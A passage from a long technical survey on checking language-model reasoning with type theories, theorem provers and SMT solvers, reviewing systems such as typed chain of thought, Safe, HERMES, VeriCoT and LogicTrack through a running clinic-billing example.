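This solution works because it treats nouns as types. Suppose "report" were instead a predicate defined only for objects in `Phy • Info`, while "heavy" modified predicates defined for all physical objects. Then "heavy report" would be well-typed only if every physical object carried information, and some, such as bricks, don't.

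Negation is harder, however. `ben : Doctor` is a typing judgment rather than a proposition, so the logic cannot put "not" in front of it. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo call negative sentences a challenge for this approach and have used the proof assistant Coq to test a proposal for handling them.

### Records and beliefs

Robin Cooper's type theory with records groups the parts of a situation into labelled fields. Cooper (2021), in *So what's all this structure good for?*, uses the sentence "a boy hugs a dog". The corresponding record type for "a doctor treated a patient" is

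`[x : Individual, c1 : doctor(x), y : Individual, c2 : patient(y), e : treated(x, y)]`

A record that supplies a suitable item for every field is evidence that the sentence is true. If Ana treated Ben, one such record has `x = ana` and `y = ben`, along with situations showing that Ana is a doctor, Ben is a patient and she treated him. Removing fields from the type weakens the claim. If only the first two remain, the type amounts to "there is a doctor".

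These types can serve as the objects of belief, as in `believes(carla, treated(ana, ben))`. Montague's propositions are less suitable because each is a function from worlds and times to truth values. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances therefore express the same proposition, so anyone who believes one counts as believing the other, yet people often miss such equivalences. Cooper allows two types to be distinct even if the same situations belong to both, and gives the example of Kim buying a book from Sam and Sam selling it to Kim. A record type also keeps its components, such as "boy", "dog" and "hug", which nobody can recover from Montague's function.

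### Words that shift their sense

In "The clinic treated Ben", the clinic's staff did the treating. Retoré (2013), in *A Type Theoretical Framework for Natural Language Semantics*, handles such shifts with a "Montagovian generative lexicon". Each word has a main meaning and may also have optional functions that convert it to another type. If "clinic" has an optional function from buildings to the people who work in them, the formula is

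`treated(staff(clinic), ben)`

The formula shows the shift, so an auditor can question it. If several functions could each repair a type mismatch, the sentence has several readings.

Some shifts in meaning also exclude others. Retoré's lexicon accepts "Liverpool is vast and voted", which uses the city as a place and then as its people. It rejects "Liverpool voted and won", where the winner is a football club, because the entry for "Liverpool" marks the shift from town to club as incompatible with any other. Luo's coercions mostly depend on a word's type, while Retoré attaches them to individual words. His lexicon can therefore distinguish the French nouns "classe" and "promotion", which both refer to a group of pupils, although only "classe" can also mean the room where they are taught. Attaching coercions to words gives better control over each one, but someone has to write the entries.

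### What a richer language costs

Even in these elaborate type theories, a program can always check whether a given term has a given type, but a search for a proof may never finish.

A language model also has to write the formulas correctly, which is not always harder in a more expressive language. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compares seven models' translations of the same logic puzzles into different formal languages. On average, the models got 65% of the puzzles right in first-order logic with its usual symbols and 60% in the first-order notation of NLTK, a software library. They got 54% right in answer set programming and 46% in Pyke, two less expressive rule-based languages.

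The ranking depended on the model. Answer set programming had the highest average with DeepSeek-R1, but Llama-8B solved only 7% of the puzzles with it. Notation also mattered. DeepSeek-8B solved 33% of the puzzles using the standard symbols and 16% using NLTK's, although both versions express the same logic and went to the same prover. A model's familiarity with a notation may therefore matter as much as the notation's expressiveness.

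*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) found first-order problems harder than rule-based ones. With GPT-4o as the translator, its system solved 99% and 95% of the problems in two rule-based collections but only 69% in FOLIO, a first-order one. GPT-4o scored 76% on FOLIO by answering directly, with a hint about the kind of problem. Xu and colleagues attribute the system's drop on FOLIO to the difficulty of formalising first-order logic. But more varied English may also be responsible, since human experts wrote part of FOLIO, while programs generated the two rule-based collections.

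### One pipeline, four logics

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, January 2026) tested the choice of logic more directly. It extended a pipeline from *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) that was designed for first-order event formulas. A language model translates premises, a conclusion and an explanation into logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL looks for a proof. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

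Farjami and colleagues compared first-order logic with three deontic logics: KD; DDLE, a conditional logic that ranks worlds; and DDL_CJ, which also separates what should ideally happen from what should happen once someone has broken a rule. They used 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics. The table gives, for DeepSeek-V1 and then GPT-4o, both now old models, the percentage of cases in which the pipeline reached an explanation that the prover accepted.

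| Cases | First-order | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (103) | 43 / 40 | 77 / 78 | 60 / 51 | 61 / 75 |
| Classical logic (5) | 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 | 80 / 60 |
| Common sense (10) | 90 / 80 | 70 / 50 | 70 / 60 | 40 / 50 |
| Default assumptions (17) | 53 / 71 | 82 / 76 | 59 / 65 | 53 / 88 |
| Necessity and obligation (24) | 58 / 46 | 88 / 92 | 63 / 58 | 63 / 63 |
| Bioethics (47) | 15 / 13 | 68 / 77 | 53 / 38 | 66 / 83 |

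Switching from first-order logic to KD added 34 percentage points with DeepSeek and 38 with GPT-4o, with most of the gain coming from bioethics. First-order logic did best on common sense, although with ten cases its lead over KD is only two or three arguments. KD also beat the two more elaborate deontic logics overall. Those two produced more syntax errors, up to 19% for DDL_CJ with DeepSeek, against 8% for KD and 4% for first-order logic. However, successful runs were faster with DDL_CJ than with first-order logic, averaging 50 to 60 seconds compared with more than 100.

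The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deontic operators. The first-order formulas split each action into an event and its participants, while the instructions for KD required the model to replace each action with a single letter. "Ana must treat Ben" becomes `O p` and "Ben must treat Ana" becomes `O q`, where `p` and `q` are unrelated. In this form, KD cannot show that "Ana must treat Ben" entails "Ana must treat someone". The KD formulas also contain less detail for the model to get wrong, which may explain part of KD's lead.

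An accepted explanation can also depend heavily on the revisions. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it anyway. GPT-4o succeeded only with DDL_CJ, after adding a premise that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. The proof is valid, but the new premise settles the moral question, so a reviewer would have to decide whether to accept that premise.

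### One formalism or many?

Farjami and colleagues conclude that designers should choose a logic to suit each domain. Xu and colleagues' system makes a similar choice automatically by sorting each problem into one of four kinds and sending it to a matching solver. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98% of the time, and the whole system solved 92% of a mixed set of problems. The problems came from five collections, each with its own wording template, so ordinary text may be harder to sort.

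In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) give a different reason for using a variety of logics. They warn against "logical imperialism", the rigid adoption of one foundation for everything, because users stop noticing its assumptions. For example, some mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0 to keep proofs simple. A checker that relied on such a library could prove that a clinic with no patients spends an average of zero dollars per patient, although that average is undefined.

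A modest formalism may cover most of what an auditor needs. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) extracted 443 rules from the policies of a university in Thailand and translated 79% of them into first-order logic with deontic operators. The rest failed mainly because their sentences were long or awkwardly formatted. A pattern search of all the rules, followed by a manual review of the failures, found none that needed a more powerful logic. However, the rules came from only one institution, and the system stored 12 exceptions to rules as separate annotations because standard deontic logic handles exceptions poorly.

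When Kaewsawee and colleagues tried the system on lease contracts, its average F-score for classifying rules fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and wording caused more trouble than logic. Leases often express permission with "shall be entitled to", which the system did not recognise as permission, so a separate logic for leases would not have fixed the problem.

Benzmüller and colleagues accept that a single, well-understood foundation may be the best choice for industrial verification. For other work, they recommend defining each logic within higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as individuals. `O(A)` then abbreviates a statement about acceptable worlds, and one proof assistant can handle all the logics. Farjami and colleagues ran their four logics this way.

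A shared host is particularly useful for arguments that cross domains. "Ana must treat Ben, and treating him takes an hour, so Ana must have an hour free" combines obligation with arithmetic, and two unconnected solvers could not check it. The auditor should still record which logic produced each verdict, because an explanation that passes in KD may fail in first-order logic.

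## Can the steps of written reasoning be type-checked?

A chain of thought has structure between its sentences as well as within them, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. This structure is convenient to check in arithmetic word problems, where the steps are short calculations and the quantities have units. Perrier's typed chain of thought gives each calculation a type and tests whether the steps fit together. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead turn each step into a mathematical statement and ask for a proof.

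### A small type system for arithmetic

Perrier's system has types for whole numbers, integers and fractions, and a number can carry a unit such as `count` or `usd`. Each kind of step has a rule schema, which specifies what the step takes and what it returns:

- `Extract-Number : String → ℚ`
- `Compute-Add : ℚ × ℚ → ℚ`
- `Therefore : ℚ → Answer`

ℚ is the type of fractions. Multiplication and division have schemas like the one for addition. Under the rules for units, two numbers can be added only if their units match, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is forbidden.

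Suppose a language model is asked for the total bill after Ana treated Ben three times at $40 a visit and charged $15 for bandages. The model, GPT-5 in Perrier's experiments, writes a short program that lists the premises, the operations and the answer. The table shows a correct program and a faulty one.

| | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | `v1 = 3 [count]` | `v1 = 3 [count]` |
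| Fee | `v2 = 40 [usd]` | `v2 = 40 [usd]` |
| Bandages | `v3 = 15 [usd]` | `v3 = 15 [usd]` |
| Step 1 | `t1 = v1 × v2 = 120 [usd]` | `t1 = v1 + v2 = 43 [invalid]` |
| Step 2 | `t2 = t1 + v3 = 135 [usd]` | `t2 = t1 + v3 = 58 [usd?]` |
| Answer | 135 | 58 |

The faulty program adds a number of visits to a dollar amount, which is a type error. If Ben had treated Ana on the same terms, the programs would be identical, because they represent quantities but not people.

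### From typed steps to a certificate

A checker turns the program into a graph. Some nodes hold typed values, others hold operations, and edges connect each operation to its inputs and its result. Perrier then computes several measures:

| Measure | Meaning | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of steps that fit into the graph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evidence validity | share of steps whose rule gets suitable inputs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
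| Unit validity | share of operations with compatible units | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Path exists | whether typed steps link the premises to the answer | yes | yes |

A fifth measure, the length of the shortest path, does not affect acceptance. The scores for the faulty program follow Perrier's treatment of a similar example, but they conflict with the paper's general description, in which a step that fails its type check is left out of the graph. Leaving out step 1 would break the path.

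A program earns a certificate by passing one of two gates. The relaxed gate requires a path and an evidence validity of at least 0.30. It does not check units, so it would accept the bill for $58. The strict gate requires a path, consistent numbers, and at least 0.80 on both evidence and unit validity, so it would reject that bill. These thresholds come from the paper's table of gates and differ from the ones in its prose. A program with ten operations could contain two unit errors and still pass the strict gate, because its unit validity would be 0.80, whereas a proof checker would reject a proof with a single invalid step.

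For each question, the system samples three programs and discards those that fail the gate. It returns the most common answer among the rest, or abstains if none are left.

The check also depends on the units the model assigns. In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program labels the 60 as a count, so the strict gate rejects a derivation that reaches the correct total of $940. Perrier presents this as a success for unit types, but the subtraction was sound and only the label was wrong. The opposite mistake could hide a real error. If the model labelled Ben's three visits as dollars, the gate would accept adding them to the fee.

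The ban on dividing by dollars also causes false alarms. Finding how many $40 visits Ben can buy with $120 requires dividing dollars by dollars, which gives a count.

### How much did typing add?

Perrier tested the system on 199 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The baseline was GPT-5 giving only an answer, also with three samples per question.

| | Answer only | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
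|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 19.6% | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Questions with a certified run | – | 140 | 112 |
| Accepted runs that were right | – | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Rejected runs that were right | – | 40.9% | 42.4% |

The 50-point gain over the baseline is weak evidence about the effect of typing, because the baseline wrote no reasoning. Perrier's notebook includes a stage for running ordinary chain of thought, but the paper reports no results from it. Liu and colleagues got 95.0% on GSM8K just by asking GPT-4o, an older model, to think step by step. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut off, which may have lowered both the baseline and the typed scores.

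Perrier's figures also suggest that typing explains only part of the gain. Under the relaxed gate, 511 of 586 accepted runs and 251 of 614 rejected runs were right, which is 63.5% of all 1,200 runs. If those runs are typical, writing out a program accounts for about 44 points of the 50-point gain, and the gate and the vote for about 6.

But in another experiment in the same paper, Perrier let all runs vote without certification and accuracy was 35.7%, which would mean that certification adds 34 points. That 35.7% cannot describe the same three-run votes as the paper's figure of 63.5% for correct runs. If 63.5% of the runs are right, a majority vote must get at least 45% of the questions right, even if every question it gets wrong has one correct run out of three.

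The reported run counts also don't match the experiment described. The paper reports 1,200 runs, but three samples for each of 199 questions make only 597. It reports 586 accepted runs, but the 140 questions with a certified run could supply at most 420. Six runs on each of 200 questions would make 1,200, but the paper describes no such experiment. The run-level figures probably come from a different or larger set, so the split between 44 and 6 points is only a rough estimate.

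The question-level figures are consistent with each other, and they support the method better. The relaxed system's accuracy of 69.8% is 139 of 199 questions, and only 140 questions had a certified run. The figures imply that abstentions count as failures, in which case the relaxed system gave only one wrong answer. The strict system was right on 108 of the 112 questions it answered. An auditor might accept many abstentions to get so few errors.

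We still don't know whether the types explain why accepted runs are more often correct. Easy questions may produce both programs that pass the check and right answers, and a run that was cut off may have neither a path nor an answer. Comparing accepted and rejected runs on the same question would help separate these explanations, but Perrier doesn't report that comparison.

### Proving each step in Lean

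Liu and colleagues use Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant built on the Curry-Howard correspondence. A false statement can be well typed in Lean, but it has no proof.

One of their examples concerns a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The model writes that the original price was $36, and GPT-4o turns this step into a Lean statement:

`theorem test (sale_price original_price : ℝ)`
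`  (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)`
`  (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :`
`  original_price = 36`

The first line declares two real numbers, the next two give the premises, and the last states the claim. Lean checks that the statement is well formed. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then gets up to 16 attempts to prove it, which Lean also checks. Every step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

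A small neural network turns this sequence of states into a score for the whole solution. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to judge reasoning steps, and picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 scored 49.1% with one ordinary chain of thought. Choosing among five solutions raised this to 58.1% with the best reward model alone, 55.1% with the Lean states alone, and 60.0% with both. With GPT-4o on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.0%.

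The check behind these modest gains is noisy. Liu and colleagues ran it on 43,652 steps from solutions to 500 problems. GPT-4o produced valid Lean for 30,809 of them, or 70.6% (the paper prints 72.2%), and the prover proved 25,017 of those. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 18.6% of the Lean statements as poor matches for their steps. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. The gap would probably be small even with a perfect checker, because a solution with one fatal mistake can contain many correct steps.

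Liu and colleagues note that geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in Lean. Only 873 of the translated steps were about geometry, and the prover proved 72.3% of them, compared with about 82% in algebra and number theory.

### What a failed proof means

A step may fail in Safe because it is wrong, because GPT-4o translated it badly, or because the prover was too weak. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this uncertainty by translating each Lean statement back into English and comparing it with the original step, then trying to prove both the statement and its negation. If a model claims that Ben's bill was $58, a proof that the total is not 58 is much stronger evidence of an error than a failure to prove that it is 58.

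HERMES runs these checks while the model is still reasoning, so the model can revise its approach. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on MATH-500, HERMES scored 98.4%, compared with 97.6% for a majority vote of five ordinary solutions and 96.2% for Safe. Safe therefore no longer had an advantage over a simple vote with this stronger model. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2025, HERMES raised accuracy from 50% to 70%.

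Human reviewers judged 86% of its translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. Ospanov and colleagues classified 100 unsettled steps, 30 of which involved geometry. They attribute these failures to gaps in Lean's mathematical library, which has more than 56,000 entries for algebra and about 5,800 for geometry.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined failed steps directly. One model wrote proofs in English with a Lean command for each step, and another sorted the failures by cause. Claude Opus 5 then judged 30 steps from each of several classes without seeing those labels. It found 77% to 93% of the steps mathematically sound in classes where the cause was a problem with the Lean code, such as applying an equation in the wrong direction. It also found 13 of the 30 steps sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical errors. These rates are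 approximate because the judge was a language model, but an auditor should treat a failed proof as a reason to look at a step rather than as evidence that the step is wrong.

### Typed steps beyond arithmetic

Some newer systems apply types to a wider range of reasoning. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into computations, assumptions, deductions and conclusions. A program runs most of the computations and compares the results with what the model wrote. A deduction must name its premises and a rule, such as "if A then B; A; so B", and a language model judges whether the claim follows.

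How much of the checking a program can do depends heavily on the subject. A program handled 80.7% of the checks on computations for AIME 2025, but 2.8% for short stories about family relationships. "Ana treated Ben" is more like the sentences in the family stories, so a language model would do most of the checking.

Zhong and colleagues used Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking for every part of the system and raised the model's AIME accuracy from 83.3% to 90.0%, or two more problems out of 30. When they replaced the mechanical checks with a language model's judgments, accuracy fell back to 83.3%. In a separate test on GSM8K, the full checker accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones.

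*Typed Inference Dynamics* (Mashayekhi, 2026) assigns types to changes in a record of the solver's current approaches, constraints and goals. The checker tests "local form and state invariants, not mathematical truth". On 134 hard competition problems, the typed version found a correct answer at some point on 61 but kept it to the end on only 44. Its rate of finding a correct answer at some point was less than one percentage point higher than that of a simpler structured format. Mashayekhi concedes no net gain in coverage, but argues that the record is useful because it shows where correct answers were lost.

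Types can do more when a program already holds the relevant facts. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes giving every action of a software agent a precondition in Lean. If the precondition were the clinic's billing rule, the system would block Ana's bill to Ben when the records showed only that Ben had treated Ana. Perrier's units cannot distinguish Ana treating Ben from Ben treating Ana.

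### Which errors get through?

The table shows the results of both kinds of check on mistakes in Ben's bill. The correct total is 3 × $40 + $15 = $135. The Lean column is for a translator that uses plain real numbers, as in the shirt example.

| Mistake | Perrier's strict gate | Lean proof of each step |
|---|---|---|
| "3 visits + $40 = $43" | catches it | misses it, because 3 + 40 = 43 is true |
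| "3 × $40 = $130" | should catch it through the consistency check, not through types | catches it |
| "$135", with no calculation | catches it, because no path leads to the answer | misses it if the translator supplies the calculation |
| "3 × $15 + $40 = $85" | misses it | misses it if the translator copies the swapped prices |
| "3 × $40 = $120", with no bandages | misses it | misses it if the translator leaves them out too |
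| "Ana owes Ben $135" | misses it | misses it if the statement covers only the amount |

Unit types catch a mistake that Lean accepts here, and Lean catches wrong arithmetic that a type such as `ℚ × ℚ → ℚ` allows. A designer could get both protections by defining separate types for dollars and counts in Lean. Neither check would catch the swapped prices, because $15 and $40 have the same unit and the arithmetic is correct.

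Catching that mistake requires comparing the premises with the question, and a translator can make this harder. In the shirt problem, a model that misread "60% off" as "60% of the original price" would conclude that the shirt had cost $24. A translator that followed the model's reasoning would write `sale_price = 0.6 * original_price`, and Lean would accept a proof of the wrong answer.

Zhong and colleagues guard against this by having a language model extract the facts from the question before they give it the reasoning. On AIME, this scored 90.0%, against 86.7% when one model call handled both the question and the reasoning, a difference of one problem. It scored 94.7% against 88.4% on 150 robot-planning tasks, but did slightly worse on 150 family stories, at 69.3% against 70.7%. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) requires every step to cite its justification, which can be a source,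 a computation or a fact given in the problem. A reviewer who follows the citation for "$15 a visit" back to the question would find that $15 was the price of the bandages.

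## Can a theorem prover check reasoning written in ordinary language?

Many questions people ask language models involve no arithmetic but still require drawing conclusions from premises, such as why a patient qualifies for a benefit or why a tax rule applies. An automated theorem prover can check this reasoning once it is translated into logic, and recent systems use a language model to translate it. Most of these systems follow the same basic procedure and differ mainly in what they do when a step fails, which happens often.

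### The refutation test

A language model first splits the reasoning into steps that each make a claim. It then translates the premises and the claims into formulas, using the same names throughout. Finally, a solver adds the negation of each claim to the premises and looks for a counterexample. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the prover Vampire for this. Many other systems use Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes the two parts of an SMT solver, one that handles "and", "or" and "not" and another that handles a particular subject, such as linear arithmetic.

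Take the argument "Every doctor who treated a nurse was vaccinated. Ana, a doctor, treated Ben, a nurse. So Ana was vaccinated." The solver receives three formulas, the last of which negates the conclusion:

1. `∀x∀y((doctor(x) ∧ nurse(y) ∧ treated(x, y)) → vaccinated(x))`
2. `doctor(ana) ∧ nurse(ben) ∧ treated(ana, ben)`
3. `¬vaccinated(ana)`

When x is Ana and y is Ben, the second formula meets the conditions of the first, which then implies `vaccinated(ana)`. This contradicts the third formula, so the three formulas are unsatisfiable, meaning they cannot all be true together, and the conclusion follows.

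Now suppose the second formula contains `treated(ben, ana)` instead. The rule covers doctors who treated a nurse, and here a nurse treated a doctor. The solver can construct a situation in which Ana is an unvaccinated doctor, Ben is a nurse, Ben treated Ana, and there were no other treatments. All three formulas are true in this situation, so the conclusion does not follow.

Finally, if we restore the original order but leave out the premise that Ben is a nurse, the solver finds a different counterexample, in which Ben is an accountant.

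A second query adds the claim instead of its negation, to test whether the premises rule the claim out. The table shows both queries, as well as a case with the premise "No doctor was vaccinated" added to the original argument.

| Version | Can Ana be unvaccinated? | Can Ana be vaccinated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | yes | the claim follows |
| Ana and Ben swapped | yes | yes | open |
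| Ben's job left out | yes | yes | open |
| "No doctor was vaccinated" added | no | no | the premises conflict |

The swapped argument and the incomplete one get the same result, although one reverses the roles and the other only omits a detail. An auditor has to read the counterexamples to tell them apart. In the last row, the refutation test would "prove" both that Ana was vaccinated and that she was not, because anything follows from contradictory premises. A careful system therefore first checks whether the premises contradict each other.

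A solver may also run out of time, but this seems rare for single steps. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) ran the same step checks on three SMT solvers with a limit of five seconds per query, and no query timed out.

A chain of thought can consist of true statements that never lead to its conclusion, so checking each step against the premises is not enough. Zheng and colleagues therefore also search for a set of correct steps that together entail the conclusion. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both answer a puzzle correctly, but only GPT-4o's steps together entail the answer. Two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's steps have no support, and another contradicts the premises.

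Zheng and colleagues applied this method to 10,830 pieces of reasoning from ten models. It correctly translated more than 99% of the sentences in two simply worded collections and did less well on FOLIO, whose English is more varied. However, it translates a problem again whenever the prover's result for the conclusion differs from the answer key. An auditor checking a new question has no answer key, so the method may be less reliable in use than in these tests.

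### Finding the premises a text leaves out

People rarely state every premise, and neither do models. VeriCoT, a system by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, tries to fill the gaps. It works through a chain of thought in order and keeps a growing list of established formulas. For each step, it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step, reusing existing predicates where it can and declaring new ones where it must. If this keeps failing, the step is *untranslatable*.
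2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas contradict the step. If they do, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. Z3 tests whether they entail it. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they do neither, a language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the established formulas and tests the step again. If it still does not follow, the step is *ungrounded*.

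Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The model writes that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The birth year alone does not entail this because no formula connects birth years with ages. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. The source document supplies the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

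If the model had claimed Charlie was "at most 15", the step would only be ungrounded by Feng and colleagues' own formulas, because an age of 10 satisfies both "at most 15" and "at most 18". They write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but that would require a further premise that sets a minimum age.

Their three examples of real failures show what the labels can cover:

- *Ungrounded:* In a puzzle about animals, the model correctly notes that the mouse eats the tiger but adds that nothing else eats anything. The puzzle also has a rabbit that eats a dog, so the addition is false. The model's final answer is right anyway.
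- *Contradiction:* A biomedical answer describes a channel in cell membranes that passes molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). It concludes that large therapeutic molecules can pass through. VeriCoT had added a common-sense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.
- *Untranslatable:* In a tax case, the model remarks that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic has no way to express this possibility.

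The contradiction depends on a premise that a language model supplied, so anyone who doubts the premise should doubt the label too. Steps that pass can also depend on supplied premises. If the argument about Ana omits Ben's job, VeriCoT could find it in the clinic's records and complete the proof. If the argument reverses the roles, a language model could propose `treated(ana, ben)` as the missing premise, and Z3 would find no contradiction because two people can treat each other. The invented treatment would have to be caught by VeriCoT's optional check, in which another language model judges whether each premise comes from the source or is acceptable common sense.

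The judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises that VeriCoT attributed to a source and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. It rated only 77% to 81% of the common-sense premises as necessary for their steps.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (puzzles that a program generated from facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote the reasoning and ran VeriCoT. A chain of reasoning passed only if every step passed. The row for failed chains is calculated from the paper's other figures.

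| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that passed without the premise search | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Almost no chains passed without the premise search, which shows how much of this reasoning rests on unstated premises. A pass was good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter but much weaker evidence on the other two collections. Only about 86 and 56 chains passed there, and the difference in accuracy between passing and failing chains amounts to three to five answers in each collection. Most chains that failed also had right answers, so an auditor who rejected every failed chain would discard many correct answers.

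When Feng and colleagues showed the model VeriCoT's findings and asked it to revise, pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy barely changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two datasets. Some of the repairs are also less impressive than the pass rates suggest. In the tax case, the model passed by deleting its remark about jurisdiction, which the answer did not need. But a system that rewards deletion may train models to omit expressions of doubt.

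### Checking each step as the model writes it

VeriCoT checks the reasoning only after the model has finished, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled every later step. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next. The model has to write every step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation that states any background assumptions ("a father is a parent"), and the new conclusion. Another model translates these parts for Z3, which runs the refutation test.

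Each step then gets a reward

`SBR = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification`

where λ sets the balance between the two scores. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the question, the background assumptions are acceptable and the formulas are consistent with each other. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation keeps failing. An undecided step gets partial credit, a fixed number α between 0 and 1.

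If a step's reward is below 0.8, or the average so far is below 0.5, LogicTrack backtracks and prompts the model to rewrite the step, with an explanation of what went wrong. After two failed attempts, it accepts the best version and moves on, so a finished chain may still contain steps that failed.

Two features of the reward limit what a good score can mean. The first is the partial credit, which Hu and colleagues justify on the grounds that a step may be too hard for the solver without being wrong. But the description sets no separate score for a step that the premises neither entail nor contradict, so the swapped argument about Ana would apparently earn the credit too. With equal weights, a well-grounded step of this kind would reach the threshold of 0.8 if α were 0.6. The second feature is that the fidelity score depends on a language model. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the background assumptions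 are acceptable, but it also does the translation and may miss its own mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack on eight benchmarks with seven models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Average accuracy rose for every model, from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 7.8 points for GPT-4o-mini. The share of problems with both a right answer and a fully verified chain rose more, for example from 21.5% to 46.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Some of this increase follows from the method's design, because LogicTrack retries steps until they pass the same kind of check that produces the score.

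The averages also hide cases in which verification and accuracy moved apart.

| Model and benchmark | Unverified steps, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASC | 44.7% → 16.3% | 84.9% → 75.3% |
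| Gemini 2.5, SARA | 55.0% → 68.4% | 77.9% → 77.2% |

The first row is what a designer would hope for. In the next three, far more steps passed but accuracy fell. The percentages for FOLIO are consistent with a loss of only two answers out of 116. The losses on LogiQA (reading comprehension) and QASC (school science) are harder to dismiss, at about 13 answers out of 176 and 7 out of 73. Accuracy may have fallen because the model replaced useful informal steps with ones that are easier to prove but contribute less. In the last row, LogicTrack left more steps unverified than before.

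An experiment on SARA with GPT-4o-mini suggests that the two parts of the reward have different effects. The fidelity score, which checks where the premises came from, raised accuracy from 60.3% to 71.0% when used alone, but it also raised the share of unverified steps from 32.6% to 37.2%. The solver's score, which checks whether the conclusions follow, raised accuracy to 73.2% when used alone and cut unverified steps to 15.8%. Using both scores left accuracy at 73.2% and cut unverified steps to 10.8%. The fidelity score alone was therefore enough for most of the gain in accuracy.

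### Revising an explanation until it can be proved

For their comparison of logics, Farjami and colleagues extended a pipeline that Xin Quan, Marco Valentino, André Freitas and colleagues had built around the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The pipeline tests whether a premise and a short explanation together entail a conclusion. If they don't, a language model revises the explanation. The version in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* finds where the proof fails and allows up to ten rounds of revision.

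In one example, the premise describes a man and a woman sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that people are outside. The explanation adds only that a man and a woman are at the park. The system first translates these sentences into event formulas, then has Isabelle try to prove "False" from the assumptions. A successful proof would show that the assumptions contain a contradiction. If there is no contradiction, a tool called Sledgehammer sends the problem to several automated provers.

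When they all fail, a language model writes a proof sketch, a series of smaller claims that should lead to the conclusion. A program helps by deriving implications from the explanation with simple logic, such as "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C". Sledgehammer then tries to prove each claim in the sketch. Here it can prove that there is a man and a woman, but not that they are people who are outside, because no assumption connects being at a park with being outdoors. The language model receives the failed claim and revises the explanation.

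If the argument about Ana left out Ben's job, a sketch of it might contain the claims "Ana is a doctor who treated Ben", "Ben is a nurse" and "the rule applies to Ana". The provers would fail to prove the second claim, which is more useful feedback for the model than a report that the whole argument failed.

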